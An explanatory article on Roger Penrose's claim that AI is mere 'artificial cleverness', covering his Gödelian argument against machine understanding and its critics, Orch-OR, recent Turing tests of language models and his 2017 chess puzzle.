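# Roger Penrose on modern AI and "artificial cleverness"

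## What Penrose has said about AI since 2020, and what "artificial cleverness" means

Roger Penrose, born in 1931, is an English mathematical physicist at the University of Oxford. He shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing that black holes are a robust prediction of Einstein's general theory of relativity. Outside physics he is best known for arguing that the human mind does something no computer can do. He made that case in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The title of his 1996 chapter, *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, sums up both books fairly well. Interviewers have kept asking him about AI through the 2020s, and his answer has hardly changed. He says that the machines don't understand anything and aren't conscious, and that "artificial cleverness" would be a better name for what they have.

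Penrose's claim is about computation as mathematicians defined it in the 1930s. A computation is any process that a machine could carry out by following fixed rules step by step. Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others arrived at different-looking but equivalent definitions, which is why Penrose treats the concept as perfectly clear. Turing's definition uses an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Turing also showed that one "universal" machine can do the work of all the others, given the right program. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory. Faster chips and more data make it more useful, but it can still only perform computations. A process is non-computable if no computation could reproduce it, however long it ran.

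A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, belongs to this category. It is a neural network, made of many simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections between them. A training program adjusts these connections, using an enormous amount of text, until the network is good at predicting what comes next. To answer a question, the model predicts a small piece of text, adds it to the conversation and predicts again. Nobody has written out rules of grammar for it, but every step, including training, is arithmetic on a computer. Penrose's argument, if it works at all, therefore applies to ChatGPT just as it applied to the machines of 1989.

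### The record since 2020

Penrose has said most of this aloud, and much of it circulates as automatic transcripts that don't identify the speakers. Readers can easily mistake an interviewer's words for his, so dates and speakers matter more here than usual.

Penrose's first statement on AI this decade is in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Roger Penrose*, released in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. He described "bottom up" systems, neural networks that see "a zillion different things" and learn to choose one over another by picking up on little signals. The transcript then includes the line "There's no understanding in that whatsoever". It has no speaker labels, but the line is almost certainly Penrose's, because the next speaker complains that this is a bit human-centric and the reply points to the hunting dogs Penrose had just been describing. A milder remark just before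 it, that this "doesn't feel like understanding", is probably Fridman's. Penrose had already expressed the same opinion in a mid-1990s Times Higher Education profile, *The ascendancy of man*, where he called it "simply wrong" to think that neural networks would develop something like human understanding if people trained them long enough.

In December 2020 Penrose spoke to Thomas Fink for the *Spectator*. Fink reports in *Roger Penrose's singular mind* (2020) that Penrose doubted the "technological singularity", the moment when machines reach general intelligence, would ever come, and pointed out that the experts keep moving the date back. Penrose himself worried about what people would come to believe about the machines. These comments concerned AI in general. The *New Scientist* interview, Brooks's *Cosmic thoughts* (2022), contains nothing on AI. Penrose says there that consciousness "must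 be beyond computable physics", but he is talking about brains. The issue is dated 19 November 2022, eleven days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In his later interviews, Penrose talks about computation in general rather than chatbots, though the titles sometimes suggest otherwise. He took part in a debate with the physicists Max Tegmark and Sabrina Gonzalez Pasterski that was released as *Could ChatGPT be conscious?*, a video the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, but the name ChatGPT comes from the organizers' title. In 2024 he talked with Zina Jarrahi Cinker at XPANSE about why consciousness goes beyond computable physics. The video, FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, appeared only on 6 November 2026, so its date is not evidence that he has commented on this year's systems. In Inner Cosmos' *Is consciousness related to quantum physics?* (1 July 2025), the neuroscientist David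 Eagleman asked him whether some forms of human insight are beyond any algorithm. Penrose, who had just explained that an algorithm is a technical word for a computer program, answered "Absolutely right" and again kept to algorithms in general.

The most direct of the recent statements is This Is World's *Gödel's theorem debunks the most important AI myth* (2025), an interview that the video channel published on 22 February 2025. Its main argument is that AI systems calculate without knowing what they are doing, and that they will not become conscious because they run on computable processes. This is a paraphrase because a machine-made summary under the channel's handle, mk_thisisit, attributes many of the remarks only to "the speaker", who could be Penrose or the interviewer. The summary also includes a doubt about whether the recent Nobel Prize for neural networks was really a prize for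 physics, which sounds like Penrose but could have started with the interviewer.

Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"*, a trade-press report of the same views, quotes Penrose as saying that these devices will not be conscious "unless they bring new ideas". Its headline presents this as meaning that AI might count as intelligent once it develops its own ideas. But "they" may refer to the engineers, since Penrose has long held that a device could be conscious if its builders used physics that nobody yet has. In that case, the headline wrongly attributes this test of intelligence to him.

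In these quotations Penrose speaks of computers, algorithms, neural networks and "these devices", but doesn't name ChatGPT. That is consistent with his argument, which is about all computation. His admirers and critics therefore have his view of computation in general, but know very little about what he thinks of any particular thing a language model has done.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase is older than the 2025 interview. Fair Observer's *Outside the Box* (2023), a column of 11 September 2023, opens with Penrose's remark that AI should be "AC, artificial cleverness", and asks ChatGPT to comment. ChatGPT replied that the choice between the two words was a matter of semantics and philosophical interpretation. The phrase goes back at least to 15 May 2018, when Penrose gave the keynote at the AI for Good summit, a United Nations event in Geneva. The transcript, Penrose (2018),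 *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote*, consists of rough live captions full of mishearings, but it labels the speakers. The moderator, Stephen Ibaraki, asked what was right and wrong with the term "artificial intelligence". Penrose answered that the word "intelligence" had always made him nervous, and that "artificial cleverness would be okay". He suggested the initials "AC" when Ibaraki began to wonder aloud what to call the field.

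His reasons came as a short chain of implications between three words. He said he wouldn't like to define any of them, but thought the links between them were plain from ordinary usage:

1. A thing that is intelligent must understand. To call a device intelligent when it has no understanding is "a misnomer".
2. A thing that understands must be aware. It would be odd to credit a device with understanding if there were no awareness in it.
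3. Present machines are not aware.

It follows that they don't understand and aren't intelligent. But in the same answer, Penrose called their achievements amazing and a tremendous advantage. He also said that he was only giving his opinion and that other people would probably disagree.

In the This Is World interview, he explained the distinction with a comparison from teaching. He said, in effect, that some mathematics students are clever at reproducing what they have learned but don't understand it. Such a student might differentiate every function on an exam by applying the rules, but be unable to say what a derivative is for or notice when an answer is absurd.

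The comparison is good, but it supports only part of the chain of argument. It shows that someone can perform skillfully without understanding. It can't show that understanding needs awareness, because the student is fully aware and still doesn't understand the calculus. Teachers ordinarily find such students out by asking them something they haven't practiced. If machines are like those students, perhaps we could use much the same method to investigate whether a machine understands.

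### The cerebellum, the pianist and the hunting dogs

Penrose's second example of cleverness without understanding is the unconscious control of skilled movement. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says he thinks a pianist doesn't consciously will a little finger down on the right key at the right moment, and is more likely to be conscious of the feeling of the piece. Similarly, a tennis player may think that a ball into a particular corner will be awkward for the opponent, without thinking about which muscles to move. Penrose attributes this detailed control to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. He says it has more neurons and more connections than the cerebrum, the convoluted part above it. He also says that, as far as anyone knows, the cerebellum works entirely without consciousness, though he grants that this is slightly controversial.

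In Geneva he used the example to say how far AI might go, and thought it very likely that machines would reach the level of the cerebellum. With Fridman he used it to argue against the idea that consciousness appears once there is enough computation, since the cerebellum does a huge amount of computing and seems to feel nothing. That is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks the amount of computation matters most, but much less of one for someone who thinks its organization matters, since they can answer that the cerebellum is organized in the wrong way. Penrose also finds the layout of the cerebrum absurd for a computer, with vision at the back and each hand controlled by the opposite side, and concludes that something else must be going on there. This argument seems weak, because evolution has left many awkward layouts in animal bodies and nobody takes them as evidence of new physics.

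In Geneva, Penrose compared the cerebrum to a programmer and the cerebellum to the program. Someone learning to drive works out consciously what each movement of the arm will do to the car, and after a while the cerebellum takes over. On this view, cleverness is a product of understanding that the person already had. This is about right for a program that someone wrote line by line, but it fits neural networks, including language models, less well. Penrose noticed this at the time, remarking that people may have no idea what such a network is really doing and understand only the general principles by which it improves. The network picks up what it learns in training, without a programmer having understood it first.

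Penrose does not think consciousness is limited to humans. He told Fridman about African hunting dogs he had seen in a film, probably one of David Attenborough's. One group hides beside a river while the other goes around behind the antelopes and, yelping, drives them toward the water, where they have to slow down and the waiting dogs pounce. Penrose sees "some element of conscious planning" in this, though he admits he has no idea how the dogs do it. He tells a similar story about elephants that made a long detour to handle and caress the bones of the leader's dead sister, and he thinks octopuses clearly have the same quality, although they evolved along a completely different route.

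In each case, Penrose watched animals behave in ways that seemed to show planning or feeling, and inferred that they had minds. He doesn't draw the same inference for neural networks, however well they perform. There may be a good reason for treating them differently. A dog has neurons and a long evolutionary history, as humans do, and nobody trained it on a vast record of other dogs' hunts. But behavior alone can't justify the difference. Penrose's reason for discounting the machines' performance is his argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result about the limits of any fixed set of rules for proving things.

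Another difficulty is that Penrose can't say exactly what understanding is. He told Fridman that it is "very hard to put your finger on it". The closest he came to a definition was to describe stepping back from a game to think about what you are doing when you play it. This fits a mathematician who reflects on a set of rules, but it fits the dogs poorly, because nothing in the hunt suggests that they were thinking about their own thinking. If flexible planning is enough for understanding, the dogs qualify, but a machine that plans might qualify too. If understanding requires reflection, Penrose needs better evidence about the dogs.

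People often suggest to Penrose that creativity is what machines lack. He told Fridman that he half agrees but can't do much with the idea. A person can put some funny things on a piece of paper and call the result creative, and so could a machine, but he sees no clear way to judge whether it really is. Understanding may be just as hard to define, but Penrose thinks he can prove something about it, so he has always concentrated on that.

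### Is it only a matter of words?

The obvious objection to the term "artificial cleverness" is that it rules out machine intelligence by definition, when the question should be settled by evidence. If intelligence requires understanding, and understanding requires awareness, then nothing a machine does could show that it is intelligent, because there is no agreed test for awareness.

This kind of move often draws suspicion. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, criticizes people who disqualify chatbots for faults that humans share. Users can "jailbreak" ChatGPT, or talk it out of its usual restraints, but the post's author says the same of some family members and wouldn't call them unintelligent for it. The author has also heard many people say that their dog is more intelligent than ChatGPT, and observes that they must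 be dropping some of the usual criteria for intelligence and applying the rest very leniently. Penrose's remarks about hunting dogs are open to a version of this charge.

Other people use "intelligence" differently, including some who agree with Penrose that present machines are not conscious. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (2026), Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi, who study consciousness in the brain, and Ned Block, a philosopher of mind, argue from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. On their usage, a system could be highly intelligent and feel nothing, and "artificial intelligence" would be an accurate name for it. One can therefore accept that no present machine is conscious and still see no reason to rename the field.

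This objection would be close to fatal if Penrose had only the chain of three words. His best reply is his argument from Gödel's theorem, which is supposed to show that understanding cannot be a computation. That argument has no premise about awareness or about how people use the word "intelligence". If it holds, it is a discovery that machines lack understanding, and the name "artificial cleverness" merely reflects that discovery.

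Penrose also thinks that understanding has practical effects and isn't just a matter of definition. He likes to draw a cartoon of a prehistoric mathematician absorbed in a theorem while a saber-toothed tiger prepares to eat him. In the distance, the mathematician's cousins are growing crops and trapping a mammoth. Penrose says that a talent for theorems was no use for survival, but general understanding was a tremendous advantage, and natural selection favored it. If understanding helped people survive, it should make an observable difference to what they can do.

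In Geneva, someone in the audience asked Penrose how machine learning could get from spotting patterns to reasoning. He replied that it isn't going to understand, and that people have to put their own understanding in. To encourage the engineers, he added that once a person sees clearly which piece of understanding a program lacked, it may be possible to turn that piece into an algorithm, so that the program won't make the same mistake again. He had seen what was missing in this way when a chess program blundered in a position he had devised. Because people can keep making such fixes, it is hard to test his claim by looking for tasks at which machines fail. A single success wouldn't refute him, and a failure would be only weak evidence for him, since the next version may well get it right. His claim therefore rests on his general argument about rules and what lies beyond them.

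## From Gödel's theorem to the claim that computers cannot understand

Penrose came across this general argument in 1952–53, when he was starting graduate work in algebraic geometry at Cambridge and sat in on a course in mathematical logic by a lecturer named Steen. In a reply to critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) recalls that until then his views had been close to "strong AI", roughly the belief that a computer running the right program would have a mind. He had heard vaguely of Gödel's theorem and worried that it put some mathematical truths beyond human reason, but Steen's lectures convinced him that it did not.

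### The theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules in which a computer can check every proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of its axioms is that no whole number comes before 0. A system is sound if it proves only true statements, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove something false.

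Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. This turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers, which a system of arithmetic can express. For any system F that contains enough arithmetic, he could then construct a sentence G that means, once decoded, "F has no proof of G". This is F's Gödel sentence. If F is sound, the rest takes three steps:

1. Suppose F proves G. Then G is false, because G means that no such proof exists.
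2. A sound system never proves anything false. So F does not prove G.
3. That is exactly what G means. So G is true.

F therefore leaves at least one truth unproved. Wrigley explains in *Gödel and the nature of the mind* that adding G to the axioms doesn't fix this, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence.

F can't prove G even if we assume only that F is consistent, which is a weaker assumption than soundness. If F proved G, F could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Gödel's second theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The two results are closely linked, since even Peano arithmetic can prove that G is true exactly when F is consistent. Consistency can also be described in terms of a computer program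 that goes through all of F's proofs one by one and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. F is consistent exactly when this program never halts.

### What Penrose took from it

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Penrose said that Steen had explained Gödel's theorem in a way that most people don't. Steen's argument was that a proof gives someone reason to believe a statement only if they have looked through the rules of proof and seen why each one is valid. But anyone who trusts the rules to give only truths must also accept that the Gödel sentence is true, though the rules can't prove it. Penrose said this "blew my mind". He concluded that understanding why the rules work takes a person beyond the rules, and so cannot itself consist of following rules.

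The philosopher J. R. Lucas published a similar argument in 1961. In its simplest form it runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures a mathematician's insight, so that F proves just what the mathematician can see to be true.
2. The mathematician can see that F is sound.
3. So the mathematician can see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
4. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence.
5. So F does not capture the mathematician's insight after all.

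The argument does not depend on the choice of F. Any program that produces mathematical statements corresponds to some formal system, so if the argument works, no program captures the insight.

Step 4 is Gödel's theorem, which is not in dispute, and step 3 follows from step 2 by the reasoning above. The opening supposition is made only to be refuted, but it already idealizes a good deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports Daniel Dennett's complaint that people don't sit around uttering theorems, but joke, make slips of the tongue and contradict themselves. David Boyer added that everything a person ever says is finite, so a machine could store it. Lucas replied that the question is what a mind could do in principle, not what it has actually said. That seems fair, and it leaves the argument depending mostly on the claim that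 the mathematician can see that F is sound.

### Can anyone see that F is sound?

F can do most of the reasoning about G that seems to set the mathematician apart from the machine. As Detlefsen (1998) notes in *Gödel's theorems*, the proof of the second theorem essentially involves deriving "if F is consistent, then G" inside F itself. To prove G, F lacks only the premise that it is consistent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson bases his criticism on this in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, a lecture on *The Emperor's New Mind*. He argues that the claim that people can "see" the truth of G is just the claim that they can see the consistency of F. A computer that is also allowed to assume the consistency of F can prove G.

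Penrose can answer that a computer with this extra assumption is a new system, with a new Gödel sentence that the mathematician can also see to be true. But this works only as long as the mathematician can vouch for each new system. Most mathematicians would vouch for Peano arithmetic without hesitation. For the stronger systems of set theory, it is less clear what it would mean to "see" that they are consistent, and people have been wrong before, as when Gottlob Frege's attempt to found mathematics on a theory of sets turned out to be inconsistent.

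An F that captured all of a mathematician's insight would be far harder to vouch for than any of these. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that it might be too complicated for us to construct its Gödel sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers developed the point in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), where he asks what we should expect to find if our reasoning were some sound system F. We could prove "if F is consistent, then G", but we couldn't prove that F is consistent. That is compatible with everything we know about mathematicians. F might be as complex as a whole brain and look nothing like a list of axioms. A theorem of logic guarantees that an equivalent list exists, but its rules might be as hard to follow as the brain itself. Brain science might someday tell us which F we are, but that information would come from outside, and F could use it to reach the same conclusion.

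Gödel was more cautious than Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some mathematical problems of a certain kind are absolutely unsolvable. His theorem doesn't establish which of these is true.

Another possibility is that people are inconsistent. In classical logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so the theorem would put no limit on such a mind. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes rather than policies, and that we drop them when we notice them. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that what remains is consistent, because mistakes can go unnoticed. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years.

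Some sentences also cause a person the same sort of trouble that G causes F. C. H. Whiteley made one up for Lucas in 1962, and it works equally well for Penrose: "Penrose cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Penrose asserts it, he contradicts himself, because he is asserting something while declaring that he can't consistently do so. So he can't consistently assert it, and since that is all the sentence means, it is true. Penrose can follow every step of this reasoning, but only other people can assert the conclusion without contradicting themselves. Nobody would infer from this that they have a power of understanding that he lacks.

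Penrose calls such sentences a travesty of his argument because they resemble the paradox "This sentence is false." His objection is partly right, since a Gödel sentence is a definite statement about numbers, while "consistently assert" is vague when applied to a person. Aaronson suggests that the most plausible part of Penrose's position that remains may be that we can say exactly what it means for a machine to output a sentence, because we know how the machine works, and we can't yet do this for a brain. But this difference in our knowledge doesn't show that the brain does anything a machine couldn't.

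### Errors, evolution and the ideal mathematician

Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes but argues that the mistakes are correctable. His argument concerns what people can perceive in principle, and individual mathematicians often fall short of that. He is impressed that a standard for proofs exists at all, and that mathematicians can usually tell, given enough time, whether a proof meets it. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would fail too.

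This last claim seems too strong. Engineers and physicists rely on a modest part of mathematics, which a hidden contradiction in the outer reaches of set theory needn't damage. Feferman (1995) argues in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that all the mathematics science uses can apparently be carried out in a system no more doubtful than Peano arithmetic. Penrose also grants that his reply leaves open whether mathematicians are computers that strive toward a non-computable ideal without reaching it. He finds it hard to see how computers could have access to such an ideal, but that doesn't prove they couldn't.

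His main argument against the idea that we run on an F too complex to recognize is about evolution. Such an algorithm would have to deal correctly with questions beyond the reach of standard set theory. He thinks natural selection could hardly have produced it, for the reason he gives in his cartoon of the mathematician and the tiger. He considers the hidden algorithm very far-fetched, but doesn't say it is logically impossible.

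Penrose is surely right that evolution didn't select for set theory. But it might have selected for a general ability to learn and reason, which people much later applied to mathematics. Nothing in the evolutionary story shows that this ability is non-computable. Penrose anticipates something like this objection and considers robots that learn mathematics through methods such as neural networks and simulated evolution. The finished robots might be unfathomable, he says, but their builders would know the learning procedure and could in principle use it to construct the formal system that the robots embody. This reply is incomplete, because knowing exactly how a system learned doesn't show that everything it learned is true.

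### The revised argument in *Shadows of the Mind*

Penrose also has an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Most of his critics missed it, and he complained that Chalmers was the only one of nine commentators to discuss it.

A mathematician supposes "I am F", meaning that F contains every method of proof that humans can in principle use. The mathematician trusts those methods, and so must take F to be sound. F′ is the system F with the added assumption "I am F". On this supposition, F′ is also sound, so its Gödel sentence is true. The mathematician reached this conclusion using only F's methods and the added assumption, all of which F′ contains, so F′ should be able to prove the sentence too. But no sound system can prove its own Gödel sentence. The supposition therefore leads to a contradiction, so the mathematician is not F, whatever F may be.

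Chalmers thought this much better than the earlier argument, but blamed the contradiction on the reasoner's certainty that it is consistent, rather than on the assumption that it is a computer. Any reasoner with that certainty, computer or not, contradicts itself when it considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." It can work out that believing the sentence would make it inconsistent. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it doesn't believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence means, so now it does believe it. Penrose's argument relies on the same certainty, and perhaps we are sound but can't know it beyond all doubt.

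Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it may assert only that particular computations never halt. A reasoner that always got these statements right could consistently believe in its own reliability, because Chalmers's sentence about belief isn't a statement of this type. This is a good answer to the paradox as Chalmers gave it, but it is less clear that it saves Penrose's argument. Even if the final conclusions concern only computations, the argument still requires reasoning about "I am F" and about everything humans can prove.

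Later logicians have concentrated on this difficulty. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, calls the revised argument the most sophisticated one for the view that no machine can capture the mind. He finds that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply even to sentences about truth and provability. Logicians usually forbid this because it gives rise to paradoxes like "This sentence is false". Koellner sets out a natural system that permits it and shows that Gödel's cautious either-or conclusion is provable there. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* is more negative, concluding that no consistent theory can formalize the argument in a straightforward way. Penrose's general strategy does succeed in one reasonable theory, but only by exploiting what the paper calls a pathological feature.

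Feferman, a leading logician, is an especially interesting critic because he agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible. He listed a series of technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, including a confusion between consistency and a stronger property, and Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman didn't think the errors defeated the argument, but he complained that even the corrected version did nothing to strengthen his existing belief. He thought the better evidence was that mathematicians find proofs through hunches, insight and experience, not by working through every possible derivation. But that evidence concerns one crude kind of machine and has little bearing on a machine that has learned to make good guesses.

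Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, challenges this argument by claiming that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert originally had in mind. He describes a procedure that takes any given derivation and builds a proof, within Peano arithmetic, that this derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works. He concludes that machines don't have the blind spot that Lucas and Penrose attribute to them. But Artemov stresses that Gödel's theorem still stands, and the system still can't prove the single general statement that no derivation ends in a contradiction. Penrose could reply that going from "each case is provable" to "all the cases are true" requires understanding. So Artemov's result makes the limitation that the argument relies on look much less serious, but doesn't remove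 it.

### What it means for a language model

A large language model is a computation, so Penrose's argument applies to it if the argument succeeds. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) likewise argues that these models have the limits that Gödel and Turing discovered. But such limits show that machines fall short of people only if people don't share them. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), which also draws on Gödel and Turing to study the limits of AI, explicitly avoids claiming that AI and human reasoning differ in this way.

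The theorem is also hard to apply directly to a chatbot. Gödel's result is about consistent systems, and a chatbot makes mistakes and may contradict itself from one conversation to the next. It can print any sentence, including the Gödel sentence of any system. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) concedes that a language model on its own may not meet the conditions of such theorems, but argues that the limit returns once engineers connect it to a program that checks proofs. This is right if the combined system accepts only what the checker approves and the checker's rules are sound, because it will then never accept the Gödel sentence of those rules. But the same limit would apply to a human mathematician who had to get every result past that checker.

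Penrose might prefer to idealize the model as he idealizes the mathematician, setting aside its errors as correctable. Perhaps that would leave a sound system with a Gödel sentence. But nobody could work out this system from the billions of numbers inside the model, let alone see that it was sound. Benacerraf's worry about the brain applies almost unchanged to the model, even though the engineers know exactly how they trained it.

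A language model can also explain why Peano arithmetic can't prove its Gödel sentence, G, why G is true if the system is consistent, and why nearly everyone believes that it is consistent. Steen gave his students the same explanation. Penrose's natural reply is that the model is only repeating what it picked up in training and does not see why any of it is true. That may be so, but Gödel's theorem can't show it, because the theorem is about which statements a system can prove, not whether there is any understanding behind them. Aaronson thinks the whole argument comes down to the claim that a computer could say it perceives the truth of G, but when a person says so, they "really mean it". The obvious response, he adds, is to ask how anyone knows that it doesn't feel like anything to be a computer.

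Penrose wants his case to rest on more than inner feeling. He wrote in 1996 that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer without genuine understanding, at least in most cases. A critic had pointed out that a computer could in principle store a person's answers to every possible question. Penrose objected that the store would have to be exponentially larger than anything in the person, and that whoever filled it with correct answers would need to understand them. Aaronson replies that this changes the subject. If the issue is whether a program of reasonable size could imitate a person, it is a question of efficiency, which Gödel's theorem doesn't settle. If a perfect imitation still wouldn't count, Penrose has given up his claim that computers can't even simulate human understanding.

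### From the argument to the brain

Penrose rejects any mystical explanation of the mind. If understanding is physical and no computation can reproduce it, then some physical process must be non-computable, and the only candidate he could find was the "collapse of the wave function" in quantum mechanics. A computer can follow Newton's mechanics, Einstein's relativity and the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, as closely as one likes. But the Schrödinger equation lets a particle be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, while a measurement finds only one of them. This change is the collapse, and the usual theory gives only the probabilities of its outcomes. Randomness isn't enough for Penrose, who suspects that an undiscovered theory involving gravity fixes each outcome in a non-computable way. The introduction to *Artificial Intelligence Versus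 Natural Intelligence* (2022), by Penrose, Severino and colleagues, reports that he still singled out collapse in a 2018 talk in Milan. He had no idea where it could matter in the brain until the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff read *The Emperor's New Mind* and wrote to him about microtubules, tiny protein tubes found in nearly all cells. On their theory, "orchestrated objective reduction", microtubules in neurons hold superpositions until these collapse by themselves. They propose that each collapse produces a bit of "proto-consciousness", that the brain somehow organizes many of these into an experience, and that the resulting states alter the connections between neurons.

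The main objection is that the brain is warm and wet, and its surroundings should destroy such quantum states long before they could do anything useful. Penrose conceded in 1996 that keeping them going within microtubules, and especially from one neuron to the next, was a fundamental problem. An ordinary quantum computer in the head wouldn't support his argument either, since everything it does is computable. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he called the evidence that anesthetics act directly on microtubules "fairly impressive", but said he couldn't judge its strength. He also said that no experiment had yet shown that gravity causes collapse, though the physicist Dirk Bouwmeester was developing one that might. Neither line of work would be enough to show that the brain does anything non-computable, because anesthetics could act on microtubules for ordinary chemical reasons, and gravity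 could cause collapse without making the outcome non-computable. Penrose accepts that no experiment could detect non-computability directly; physicists would have to confirm a theory that implied it. As of 2026 there is no such theory to test, and Aaronson, in *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!*, sees "no evidence whatsoever" for a physical process, in the brain or outside it, that reliably solves problems no computer can.

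## Conversation, chess and mathematics as tests of the claim

Until physicists have a non-computable theory of collapse to test, most of the evidence has to come from what machines can and can't do. Whether performance counts as evidence depends on one's view of the mind, and Penrose distinguishes four views in *Shadows of the Mind*. At one extreme, thinking is just computation, and any machine running the right program would be aware. At the other, no science could ever explain awareness. The two views in between agree that awareness comes from the physical workings of the brain. On one, which Penrose associates with the philosopher John Searle, a computer could imitate everything a person does and still feel nothing. Penrose himself thinks a computer couldn't even imitate everything a person does, because the brain depends on physics that no computation can simulate.

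A machine that talked and proved theorems exactly as people do would therefore be a serious problem for Penrose's view, but not for Searle's. Penrose's view implies that machines will always fail at some task, however much their speed, memory and programs improve, though it doesn't specify which task. In *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, a talk in Oxford, Penrose (2019) used examples from chess and mathematics to argue that conscious understanding is essentially distinct from computation. So it's fair to judge the claim by how well machines do in conversation, the oldest test, as well as in chess and mathematics.

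### Conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is the person. Turing guessed that by about the year 2000 the average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

Penrose told Fink that he had taken part in such a test twice and that the computer was hopeless. The first time, he more or less gave up because it had no conception of what he was trying to say. The second time, he tried "I believe we've met before" and drew a "complete blank". This was a clever choice, since a good answer depends on noticing what the other speaker is assuming. But he spoke to Fink in 2020, so both programs predate ChatGPT, and a current chatbot has no trouble with such a remark.

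Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled Turing test in 2025. Each judge, either a student or a paid online participant, held two simultaneous five-minute text conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and then chose the one that seemed human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a young, introverted person who used slang, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 21% of the time without them. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, 23% of the time.

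GPT-4.5 easily passed the test that Turing described, but ELIZA's score shows that a pass may mean little. ELIZA fooled almost a quarter of the judges, though nobody thinks it understands anything. GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real people, which is odd if the test measures humanity. The judges apparently relied on style, and the model had been given instructions about style.

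Penrose can also point out that he said sensitive questioning would expose a machine, but never said five minutes would be enough. Expert judges with several hours would test his claim much better. Still, machines no longer show the crude failures he described to Fink, which anyone could have spotted.

### A blocked chess position

In March 2017 the new Penrose Institute published a chess position meant to defeat computers but be easy for people. It invited the public to send in solutions and hoped to scan the brains of the quickest solvers for signs of sudden insight. Penrose, whose brother Jonathan was a grandmaster, told the *Telegraph* that human minds achieve things that even the most powerful supercomputer cannot (quoted in Doggers, *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*).

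White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, which looks like an overwhelming advantage. But Black's queen, rooks, king and pawns are jammed together on one side of the board, and none of them can move. A person can see the draw in a few steps:

1. Only Black's bishops can move, and all three travel on dark squares.
2. White's pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops can never take them.
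3. White's king can stay on light squares too, where no bishop can check it, and it always has another light square to step to.
4. The game is drawn once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Neither side can force a win. White must not take a rook with a pawn, because that would let Black's pieces out, and must leave alone the pawn that shuts in Black's king. Otherwise White can only move the king around. Penrose, quoted in Futility Closet (2020), adds that Black can keep the bishops together so that the white king can't capture them.

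The chess programs of the time got this badly wrong. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that Fritz 13 put Black ahead by the equivalent of 31.72 pawns and Houdini 5 by 24.91. According to Doggers, Stockfish 8 still had Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. These engines searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions, largely by counting pieces. Houdini had searched to a depth of 34 moves, counting each side's moves separately, but the fifty-move rule takes effect only after a hundred. The three bishops also have so many pointless moves that the number of positions to examine soon becomes enormous. When Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, removed two of the bishops, Fritz found the draw within seconds.

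Friedel thought the puzzle was a poor test, though, because an engine playing White would evaluate the position as lost but still hold the draw by moving its king. He admitted that he hadn't checked whether some very old engine might take a rook instead. His objection is a problem for Penrose, whose view is about what a computer can do, because an engine that misjudges the position may still play the same moves as a person. Friedel preferred a study he had published in 1992, in which White can draw only by giving up even more material. Engines chose the wrong plan there and lost.

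*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a better investigation from Google DeepMind, tested AlphaZero, which learns chess entirely by playing against itself, on 53 puzzles that included Penrose's positions and similar blockades. A lightly trained version solved under 4% of them. The researchers then let the program start its practice games from the puzzle positions, without telling it the answers, and it solved 96%. It solved all of them after they also adjusted the counter for the fifty-move rule.

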